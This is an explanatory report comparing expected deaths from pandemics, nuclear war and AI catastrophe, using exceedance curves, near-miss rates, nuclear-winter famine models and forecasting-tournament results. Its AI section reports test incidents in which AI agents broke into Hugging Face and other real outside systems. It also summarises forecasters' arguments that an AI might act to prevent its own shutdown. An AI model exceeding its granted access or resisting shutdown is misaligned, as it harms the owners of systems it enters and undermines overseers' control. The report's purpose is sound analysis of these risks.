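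In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) used a much larger record of 395 epidemics of many diseases between 1600 and 1945, with death tolls for 182 of them. They stopped at 1945 because later vaccines and treatments cut epidemics short. They measured intensity, the share of the world's population that an epidemic kills per year, so their results are return times instead of expected deaths. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should now occur about once in 400 years, and one as intense as COVID-19 about once in 59 years.

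We can compare these studies on the 1918 pandemic. Marani and colleagues use a toll of 32 million, which was 1.7% of the people then alive and would be about 136 million today. Their return time of 400 years means a yearly chance of 0.25%. The simulated curve gives a yearly chance between 0.3% and 0.5% for 136 million deaths. These estimates are close, considering how little the two methods have in common.

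Fan and colleagues' estimate is harder to reconcile with the simulation. They cite earlier work in which a 1918-type virus, with a return time of 100 to 200 years, would have killed only 21 to 33 million people in 2015, presumably because medicine has improved. In the simulation, a pandemic of that size occurs every 35 to 50 years. Part of the gap arises because the simulation includes coronaviruses, which Fan and colleagues left out. But the simulation's figure for influenza alone is more than twice theirs, and they describe their assumptions as "probably quite conservative".

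All of these figures also depend on how often new diseases will emerge. Marani and colleagues found that the yearly chance of a 1918-scale epidemic has varied about sevenfold since 1600. If new diseases emerged three times as often as they do now, the average time between such epidemics would fall from 400 years to 127. Madhav and colleagues tested trends from a 2% yearly fall in risk to a 5% yearly rise, and the chance of a pandemic killing over 25 million people within 25 years ranged from 40% to 72%.

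### From deaths to DALYs

Comparing pandemics with other hazards in DALYs also requires the ages of the people who die. Madhav and colleagues estimate deaths in seven age groups, with the most, 710,000 a year, among people aged 20 to 39. On IHME's reference life table, this age pattern gives roughly 45 lost years per death, or 110 million lost years annually. If the risk stayed constant from 2025 to 2100, the total would be about 8 billion DALYs, not counting illness. This doesn't conflict with the Lancet Commission's figure of more than 1 billion for natural pandemics, which measures the difference between two possible futures.

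The age pattern is open to dispute. REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024), a review from a project at the University of Leeds, argues that the Ginkgo model inflates the predicted loss of life-years. If the typical victim were 70, each death would mean about 21 lost life-years, and the yearly total would fall by half. Outsiders can't easily settle this by rerunning the simulation, because Ginkgo keeps the code and some of the data private.

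The published confidence intervals, mostly within 5% to 20% of the estimates, don't help much either, because they measure only how much the results vary between samples of the simulated years. Madhav and colleagues acknowledge this and give no interval for the 2.5 million, since it would suggest more precision than the estimate has.

### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail when very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The clearest case is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size *x* falls in proportion to *x*^−α. Marani and colleagues estimate α at 0.71 for epidemic intensity. At that value, an event ten times larger is only about five times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size adds about twice as much expected harm as the step before. If sizes had no limit, the average would be infinite whenever α is 1 or less.

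A pandemic can't kill more people than there are, but the average still depends on where the analyst caps the death toll. The next table keeps the 2.6% yearly chance of more than 25 million deaths and extends the curve beyond that point with two different tails. It counts any event larger than the cap as killing exactly the capped number of people.

| Cap on the largest event | Expected deaths a year, α = 0.71 | Expected deaths a year, α = 2 |
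|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.8 million | 1.1 million |
| 250 million | 2.8 million | 1.2 million |
| 1 billion | 4.9 million | 1.3 million |
| 8 billion | 10.3 million | 1.3 million |

With the thinner tail, the cap hardly matters. With the heavier one, raising it from 100 million to everyone alive multiplies the estimate by almost six, although the evidence about pandemics of ordinary size hasn't changed at all. (Marani and colleagues fitted their exponent to intensity, so applying it to death tolls is only an illustration.)

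Studies that never mention a cap still limit expected deaths in some way. Fan and colleagues chose a formula with a tail exponent of 4/3, which guarantees a finite average. The simulation limits deaths through the ranges it uses for the viruses, such as a 29% ceiling on influenza's fatality rate, and through vaccines and control measures. It gives a 0.1% chance a year of more than 220 million deaths, while the power law in the table would give more than 0.5%. Madhav and colleagues warn that their assumptions about people's behaviour may fail for pandemics this deadly, because governments might respond far more forcefully than in any past epidemic, or societies might collapse and many more people die.

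In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended their curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity. They estimate that one should occur at least once every 12,000 years, assuming that a vaccine takes a year to arrive. Such pandemics add at least 330,000 expected deaths a year (4 billion ÷ 12,000). The 1918 pandemic killed under 2% of the population, so the estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the outbreaks it was fitted to.

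### Cirillo and Taleb's case against averages

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) argue that ordinary averages are useless for pandemics. They collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least a thousand people. The median toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million, and the Black Death accounts for about two-fifths of all the deaths. If the distribution had a finite average, the largest event's share of the total should shrink towards zero as the list gets longer, but in their data it doesn't.

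Cirillo and Taleb (2020) treat the expected death toll as finite because the world's population sets a ceiling. They transform the data so that the ceiling of 7.7 billion becomes infinity, fit a power-law tail to the transformed data, and convert the result back. This gives a "shadow mean", an average that includes disasters too rare to have appeared in the record. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the shadow mean is 20.1 million, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the data. For all 72 epidemics, it is 7 million, compared with 4.9 million.

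In "Tail risk of contagious diseases", Cirillo and Taleb object to ranking risks by expected loss. They argue that deaths from contagious disease shouldn't be compared with deaths from heart attacks or falls from ladders, because heart attacks and falls can't multiply. They would plan for the worst plausible event, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes for extreme sea levels rather than the average.

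Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on “Tail risk of contagious diseases”*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail but always a finite average, fits them just as well. He also ran Cirillo and Taleb's tests on artificial data generated from a log-normal distribution. These data showed the same apparent signs of an infinite mean, so the tests can't distinguish the two cases with only 72 events. A power law adequately described only the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths, and even there the exponent changed with the cut-off. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) likewise calls the evidence for a power law inconclusive.

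Cirillo and Taleb's own estimates support part of this reply. They estimate a tail parameter of 1.62, and any value of 1 or more means an infinite average. But the standard error is 0.52, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6 and includes values that give a finite average.

Corral's fitted tail has a finite average, but choosing it doesn't produce a lower or more stable estimate. His fitted values imply a mean of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the recorded mean. More than half of that comes from epidemics that kill more people than exist. With deaths capped at 7.7 billion, the mean is still about 14 million, twice Cirillo and Taleb's figure.

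The dyke comparison also has a weakness. A dyke builder already has a budget for one hazard and needs to know how high to build, but a health minister dividing money between heart disease and pandemics needs to know how much pandemic prevention is worth. That can be estimated from an expected loss but not from worst-case planning. For pandemics, the expected loss should be reported with the cap on deaths and the shape of the tail, because either can change the estimate severalfold.

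### Engineered pandemics

Madhav and colleagues left deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents out of their simulation. They based its outbreak frequencies on natural outbreaks, which depend on contact between people and animals. The frequency of attacks depends on how many people want to carry one out, what they can do, and who stops them. A longer list of plagues and influenza pandemics, even one going back to 429 BC, can't be used to estimate any of these factors.

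The severity estimates don't carry over to deliberate attacks either. The simulation draws each virus from ranges based on past outbreaks, but someone designing a weapon would try to get outside them. It also begins every epidemic with one infected person, while an attacker could release a virus in several cities on the same day. And an attacker can choose a virus that existing vaccines don't stop, so past responses no longer predict future ones.

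The same program can still estimate deaths from an engineered virus if someone specifies how it spreads, how often it kills and where it starts. The yearly chance of a successful attack has to come from elsewhere, in practice from forecasters and experts. If a successful attack would kill 500 million people, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would add 50,000 expected deaths a year, about 2% of the estimate for natural respiratory pandemics. A chance of 1 in 100 would add 5 million, twice that estimate.

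## Nuclear war: expected deaths built from scenarios

Since only one war has involved nuclear weapons, nobody can draw an exceedance curve for nuclear war. Analysts instead estimate two factors separately and multiply them:

expected deaths a year = yearly probability of nuclear war × deaths if one happens

The probability of nuclear war is estimated from near misses or expert surveys, and the deaths from models of fires, climate and harvests. Each factor is uncertain by about a factor of ten or more, so their product can vary a hundredfold.

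### From near misses to a yearly rate

The usual method multiplies the frequency of near misses by the fraction that would end in war, which gives a hazard rate, the chance of war per year. Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, adds a correction for incidents that governments have kept secret:

λ = N / (α × T) × p

Here λ is the hazard rate, N is the number of known incidents, T is the number of years, α is the share of incidents that historians know about, and p is the chance that an incident ends in nuclear war.

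Alfano counts an incident if a nuclear state put its forces on high alert, a warning system falsely reported an attack, or a leader made an explicit nuclear threat during a crisis. Seven incidents occurred between 1950 and 1991: the Korean War, the Suez crisis, the Cuban missile crisis, the Yom Kippur War, an American false alarm in 1979, the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and the NATO exercise Able Archer 83, which looked to some in Moscow like preparation for a real attack. The only later one was in 1995, when Russia briefly took a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile.

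Alfano then tries three sets of assumptions for the Cold War. The last column of the table adds the chance of getting through those 41 years without a nuclear war at each rate.

| Assumptions | Share of incidents known (α) | Chance of escalation (p) | Yearly rate of war | Chance of no war in 41 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.6 | 0.4% | 0.11% | 95% |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.38% | 86% |
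| Pessimistic | 0.33 | 3% | 1.6% | 53% |

The moderate rate, for example, is 7 / (0.5 × 41) × 0.011 = 0.0038. The three rates range from about one in a thousand to somewhat more than one in a hundred a year, and the peaceful end of the Cold War doesn't rule out any of them.

Alfano acknowledges that these results follow from the escalation probabilities he assumed, because eight incidents provide little data for fitting a model. In the Bayesian part of the analysis, he draws α and p at random from ranges around the values in the table to see how much the result changes. With the moderate assumptions, the median time until a nuclear war is 161 years, with a 90% interval of 11 to 2,181 years.

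The probability assigned to the Cuban missile crisis can matter more than all of these assumptions. Senior officials at the time put the odds of war between one in three and one in two. Even at one in three, the crisis adds 0.33 / 41, or 0.8% a year, to the Cold War average, which is twice the moderate estimate for all seven incidents. If the officials' odds were a hundred times too high, it adds about 0.008% a year.

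The rates also describe a period that ended 35 years ago. For the years since 1991, Alfano assumes that the rate fell to about 29% of its earlier level, or between 0.03% and 0.4% a year. But the list of incidents stops in 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance of Russian tactical nuclear use if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. A list that included 2022 would probably support a smaller fall in the rate.

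### Danger or working safeguards?

An analyst who counts near misses treats the false alarm of 1983 as a step towards war. Someone else could treat it as the failure of one component in a system that otherwise worked. Alfano's account contains evidence for both readings. Several incidents ended well only because one person departed from protocol, but commanders facing a false alarm usually had other sensors to check and some time to wait. The two readings differ on what would have happened if Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer, had passed the alarm up the chain of command, which can't be tested.

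We can learn very little about the rate of nuclear war from the number of near misses. If archives opened and the list grew from 8 incidents to 80, the formula would give a rate ten times higher, provided that p, the chance that an incident escalates to nuclear war, stayed the same. But 80 incidents without escalation are also evidence that p is low. By the usual 95% standard, 8 such incidents exclude only values of p above 31%, while 80 exclude values above about 4%. Multiplying each limit by the number of incidents and dividing by eighty years gives a maximum rate of 3% a year from the short list and 4% from the long one. Eighty years without a nuclear war would give nearly the same limit, about 1 in 27 a year, even if we had never heard of a near miss. To learn more, we have to judge how close each incident came to war.

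Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) found a similar split among nuclear specialists when they asked, in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, how an accidental nuclear explosion before 2030 would change participants' forecasts of a later catastrophe. About half of the specialists would raise their forecast, but roughly 15% of all participants would lower it, some because they expected the accident to frighten governments into reducing the risk.

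Survivorship bias may also distort the record, since nobody would compile a list of near misses in a world destroyed by nuclear war. Alfano takes this as a reason to think the list understates the danger. But the effect is probably weaker for nuclear war than for events that kill everyone, because a war that left half of humanity alive would leave people who could record it.

### What specialists and forecasters expect

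Surveys don't use the formula. Williams and colleagues, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. This table compares the answers with those from earlier surveys that Williams and colleagues collected.

| Year and group | Event | Median probability | Per year |
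|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005, 79 security experts | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022, 12 specialists | War that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 2022, 88 superforecasters | War that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2024, 110 specialists | Over 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
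| 2024, 41 superforecasters | Over 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

The first two questions cover any attack, including a single bomb, so their higher answers don't contradict the later ones. No attack occurred in the ten years after the 2005 survey, but this is only weak evidence against the experts' 20% forecast, which implied an 80% chance of no attack.

There was also wide disagreement around the medians. The middle half of the specialists' answers in 2024 ranged from 1% to 18.5%, or from 0.05% to 1% a year. That range is as wide as the gap between Alfano's optimistic and pessimistic cases, and it leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

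People disagree more when they estimate the chance that a particular crisis escalates, which is p in Alfano's formula. In 2024, Carnegie Endowment researchers ran three workshops with 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and other experts. Each participant read about hypothetical crises in which 25 people had died, then estimated the chance of each further step up to a nuclear strike on an American state. For one crisis between the United States and China, the highest and lowest estimates of the chance of a strike differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

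Much of this spread comes from multiplying many small numbers. Giving each of five steps a 10% chance produces an estimate of 1 in 100,000, while giving each step 1% produces 1 in 10 billion. The researchers think that differences among the very smallest answers mean little, but that the gap between these two is real. They attribute the disagreement mainly to conflicting beliefs about how escalation works, such as which path it would most likely take, and less to weaknesses in forecasting. Forecasters can't check their skill on this subject, because there have been only a handful of crises in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible.

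### From warheads to famine

About 12,241 nuclear warheads exist, and Russia and the United States hold over 90% of them, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026). How many people a war would kill depends on a chain of events that the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon set out for a Stanford lecture in October 2026, which CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026) summarises:

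1. The warheads hit targets. Cities contain far more to burn than missile silos do.
2. The explosions start fires, and the fires make smoke, some of it black soot.
3. Hot air lifts the smoke, while rain washes part of it out.
4. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, stays there for years and blocks sunlight.
5. The surface cools, rainfall declines and harvests shrink.
6. People starve, in numbers that depend on food stocks, trade and government.

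Toon estimates that explosions in populated areas would kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Famine and social breakdown could kill ten times as many as the explosions.

The best-known estimate of the famine comes from Xia and colleagues (2022), a team that included Toon. They fed six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, through models of climate, crops and fisheries, and calculated how much food each country would have left after it had used up its stores. Three of the six cases show the range:

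| Soot in the stratosphere | War | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 100 warheads | 27 million | 255 million |
| 37 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 250 larger warheads | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | United States and Russia, 4,400 warheads | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the last two cases as more than 2 billion and more than 5 billion deaths. Strictly, Xia and colleagues calculated how many people the remaining food could not feed. They assumed that international food trade stops. This raises the number, because some countries would still have grain to sell. They also assumed that each country shares out its food so as to keep as many people as possible alive. This lowers the number, because food is rarely shared that way in a famine.

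Nuclear war could also cause deaths over a wide area without any soot. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that even a "limited" exchange could sharply raise food prices and bring down water and power systems far from any explosion.

### How much soot reaches the stratosphere

ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a team led by Jon Reisner (2019) predicts that fires would produce and spread much less soot, with milder effects on the climate. Much of this dispute is about the fires. If a burning city has plenty of fuel and creates a strong enough updraught, the soot rises above the rain clouds and stays up for years, but most of the soot from weaker fires stays low and rain removes it within weeks. Nobody has watched a modern city burn after a nuclear attack, and Toon says there aren't even measurements of smoke from burning buildings.

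The death toll depends heavily on the amount of soot. In models by Xia and colleagues, 5 million tonnes of soot leaves 255 million people without food, a twentieth of the number at 150 million tonnes. With less than 5 million tonnes, the explosions would cause most of the deaths.

The American National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found major uncertainties at every stage of the chain and recommended that government agencies support projects to run the competing models side by side. The committee did not assess fallout. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee also wanted researchers to spend less effort on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". Estimates of expected loss need this work because they require a probability for each size of war and each amount of soot.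 The published studies mostly offer a few severe scenarios without probabilities. Toon says no federal agency has started a research programme.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up an independent panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war on climate, health, farming and economies. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives 2027 as the date for the panel's report. The panel first met in September 2025, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) describes its work as still under way in November 2026. The previous UN study of the climatic effects dates from 1988, so the Lancet Commission had no up-to-date international assessment to use when it ranked nuclear war.

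### Multiplying the two factors

This example uses two yearly probabilities and two death tolls for a war between the United States and Russia. The lower toll of 300 million assumes that little soot reaches the stratosphere, and the higher toll of 5 billion assumes the famine that Xia and colleagues describe.

| | 300 million deaths | 5 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 300,000 expected deaths a year | 5 million |
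| 1% a year | 3 million | 50 million |

The highest result is 167 times the lowest. The simulated estimate for natural respiratory pandemics, 2.5 million deaths a year, falls inside this range, so expected deaths from nuclear war could be anywhere from about an eighth to twenty times those from pandemics. At 59 lost years per death, the highest result, 50 million deaths a year, would amount to more than the 2.80 billion DALYs that the world lost to all causes in 2023. The Lancet Commission's 9.35 billion DALYs, or about 1.8 million deaths a year, also falls inside the range.

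Both corners on the right are probably too high, because they multiply the chance of any nuclear war by the toll of the largest one. Most participants in the Carnegie workshops thought a war would be more likely to stop soon after the first use of a nuclear weapon than to escalate to strikes on American states. If 70% of nuclear wars kill 1 million people, 25% kill 300 million and 5% kill 5 billion, the average toll is 326 million, and the expected loss is between about 330,000 and 3.3 million deaths a year. The wars that kill 5 billion account for 77% of those deaths. If their share rose from 5% to 20%, with fewer small wars, the expected loss would more than triple.

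Multiplying the 1% row's 50 million expected deaths a year by 75 years gives 3.75 billion, which is too high because it counts people whom an earlier war has already killed. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one war in 75 years is 53%, so if a war kills 5 billion people, the expected toll over that period is about 2.6 billion.

Estimates of how far policy could reduce the risk are closer together. The median specialist in the study by Williams and colleagues thought that six policies, including a crisis communications network and reviews of safeguards against accidental launch, would together halve the probability of a catastrophe. The median superforecaster expected a 42% cut. Both groups doubted that governments would act. The specialists gave a 15% chance of a decision on the communications network within three years.

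### Would anyone survive?

A nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would still leave about 3 billion survivors, and there is little evidence that such a war could cause extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* describes how the 2022 tournament asked about mass death and extinction separately.

To cause human extinction, a nuclear war would have to kill people in every environment they inhabit, including places far from any target. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to do this directly but would badly weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats. Extinction would then require a second disaster, such as a severe pandemic among hungry and scattered survivors.

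New Zealand is a useful test because it is far from the likely targets and grows much of its own food. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* calculates what the country could grow after a nuclear war if all trade stopped, leaving out its stocks of milk powder and frozen meat. Mixes of hardy crops such as wheat and carrots could feed the whole population, although farmers now grow far too little of them. A shortage on that scale would kill many people, but it's hard to see how it would kill everyone. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* designs balanced diets for a scenario of 150 million tonnes of soot, with the warning that industry, energy supplies and trade might not be working.

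Some scientists are more pessimistic. The Japan Times reports that Masao Tomonaga, a survivor of the Nagasaki bomb and a deputy chair of the UN panel, hopes to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". Toon thinks nuclear war could kill nearly everyone on Earth, and points to the asteroid that wiped out about 75% of known species 66 million years ago. He also says the asteroid's effects were more extreme than those of a nuclear war, and the species that survived did so without farms or grain stores.

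The reassuring evidence also has gaps. Xia and colleagues estimated how many people would have food after two years, but did not simulate the combined effects of fallout, disease and the collapse of governments over decades. No one has shown that this combination would kill the last survivors, but very few people have tried to model it.

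## AI catastrophe: probabilities taken from forecasters and experts

Since no AI catastrophe has happened, analysts ask forecasters and experts how likely one is. Researchers call this expert elicitation when it follows a set procedure. The Lancet Commission took its probabilities from a 2022 forecasting tournament that followed such a procedure.

### Why AI incidents give no death rate

The blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* why extrapolating from the deaths that AI systems have already caused can't replace opinion. There have been too few to establish a trend. Any trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current systems, and people who worry about extinction are thinking of later ones.

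There have been serious AI incidents, though. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August 2026 investigation by the evaluation organisation METR. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had not tried to hide what they did.

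In 2022, some forecasters thought the risk of catastrophe was low because AI systems would have no ill intent, or because people would not give them control of critical systems. These break-ins bear on both reasons, since the Claude models entered systems nobody had given them control of, seemingly without ill intent. The incidents are also evidence that a developer can fail to contain a model even in a test designed to study dangerous abilities.

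To turn the incidents into a death rate, an analyst would have to multiply the number of incidents a year by the chance that one of them ends in mass death, as with nuclear near misses. Neither factor is stable for AI. The number of incidents depends on how many tests companies run, how closely they check the results and how much they publish. The chance of mass death is unknown and would differ for a more capable model. A false alarm at a missile base may also be one decision away from a launch, while many more things would have to go wrong between a break-in at a software platform and millions of deaths.

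### How the 2022 tournament worked

The organisers knew that existential risk was poorly suited to a forecasting tournament. In an ordinary tournament, forecasters learn within months whether they were right, and organisers can identify the best from their scores. Shortly before this one, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on existential risk comes slowly and that good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

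The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts. They answered up to 59 questions in stages, which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in online groups with other superforecasters, and experts did so with other experts.
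3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the two sides debated again.
4. Participants submitted new forecasts.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. For example, someone might enter 1% for extinction from AI and predict that the median expert would say 3%. The organisers could score the 3% immediately against the experts' actual median. They also gave prizes for well-argued written reasons.

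The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity but took decades. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, so a future with a few thousand survivors would count.

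The organisers kept the worst outcomes from pathogens out of the main tournament because written debate about how to kill billions of people with a virus might have been dangerous. They asked about these outcomes in surveys before and after the tournament, without asking for reasons. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 73 superforecasters and only seven biology specialists answered the final survey.

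### The odds by 2100

The table gives the median probability in each group. The specialist figures come from about 30 AI specialists, 13 nuclear specialists, and seven biology specialists, who answered for both kinds of pathogen. The last row comes from a separate question, and its expert figures cover all the experts.

| Hazard | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists |
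|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, while by the specialists' figures an AI catastrophe was one and a half times as likely as a nuclear one. Both groups ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, about five times as likely as nuclear weapons. The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons second, while the specialists ranked engineered pathogens second.

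AI ranks first for extinction risk partly because forecasters thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than the others to leave almost nobody alive. Dividing the superforecasters' median extinction probability by their median catastrophe probability gives about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear weapons, 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.2% for natural ones. These figures are rough, because a ratio of medians can differ from the median of individual forecasters' ratios. Participants noted that a nuclear war would probably spare much of the Southern Hemisphere and many remote islands. Alexander suggests that an AI system could deliberately hunt down survivors, though some participants had argued during the tournament that it would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill people in very remote places.

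The ranking changes again at a lower death threshold. Around 2024, Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, estimated the chance that each hazard would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten.

| Threshold | Forecasters | Order of hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million deaths in a year, within ten years | Samotsvety | War 23%, natural pandemic 22%, AI 10%, biological weapons 2.2% |
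| Over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 2022 superforecasters | Nuclear weapons 4%, AI 2.13%, natural pathogens 1%, engineered pathogens 0.8% |
| Fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100 | 2022 superforecasters | AI 0.38%, nuclear weapons 0.074%, engineered pathogens 0.01%, natural pathogens 0.0018% |

AI moves from third to first as the threshold rises, and natural pandemics fall from nearly first to last. Even people who broadly trust the same methods can therefore disagree about which hazard is "bigger," depending on the threshold they use.

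The specialists' estimates are harder to use for ranking than the superforecasters', because each group of specialists judged its own subject. People who work on a danger may overrate it, or they may know more about it. A small check is possible for nuclear risk because other groups also estimated it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, nuclear specialists put the probability of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, experts from other fields at 0.19%, and general specialists in existential risk at 0.7%.

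### Comparing the forecasts with the record

We can compare forecasts of natural pandemics with historical evidence. The tournament included a milder question, about a natural pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. Teams mostly took a base rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year from history, and several noted that this implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3.63%, and the biology specialists' was 8.14%. Williams reports that forecasters who went lower usually cited progress in medicine.

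The simulated curve from the section on pandemics gives a yearly chance of roughly 0.86% for a pandemic that kills 80 million people, about 1% of humanity. That comes to about 49% by 2100, 13 times the superforecasters' figure. A ranking that took pandemic odds from the simulation and AI odds from the superforecasters would mix two scales, and the choice of method alone would raise pandemics by a factor of 13. It is impossible to say whether the superforecasters were similarly low about AI.

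### Why the two groups disagreed about AI

The gap between the two groups is only partly explained by superforecasters expecting powerful AI to arrive later, or not at all. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour or change the economy as profoundly. Hadshar and the institute's staff report that, under this assumption, the superforecasters who answered raised their odds of AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. This narrowed the gap from about nine-fold to six-fold.

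Most of the disagreement was therefore about what advanced AI would do. Participants who gave low odds argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, that humans would defend themselves and that regulation would work. Those who gave high odds argued that an AI system might act to prevent its own shutdown or use up resources that people need, and that people would hand over critical systems to AI because this would be much more efficient.

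*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Alexander observes that the groups mostly agreed on risks with a clear record, such as climate, and disagreed about events that had never happened.

One participant's account suggests that the debate was not very deep. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He also found that many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was hype.

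The way the institute recruited its experts probably raised their probability estimates. Some came from organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams warns against treating the experts as representative of their fields. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

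Participants with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted others' forecasts, gave lower probabilities of disaster. The probability of AI extinction was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI specialists, only five people. This seems to favour the lower odds, but the superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting each other. They are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, which would help them even if they knew nothing special about AI.

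Superforecasters and experts both still gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. When dividing $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters in the final survey put nuclear weapons first. Hadshar's explanation is that they considered AI underfunded at the margin. The same people can therefore rank hazards differently by probability than by where the next dollar should go.

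### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. (The institute counts 172 in total, presumably because many of the 59 covered several dates.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
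|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than specialists. Superforecasters gave the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. On the full set of questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for example. One group expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the other expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

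Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecast did much better than individuals, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or things that change slowly. With AI, people worry about sudden changes, and a rule that assumes no change will miss all of them.

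The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and the probability they gave to disaster. Short-run accuracy so far gives no reason to prefer the 0.4% estimate to the 3% one.

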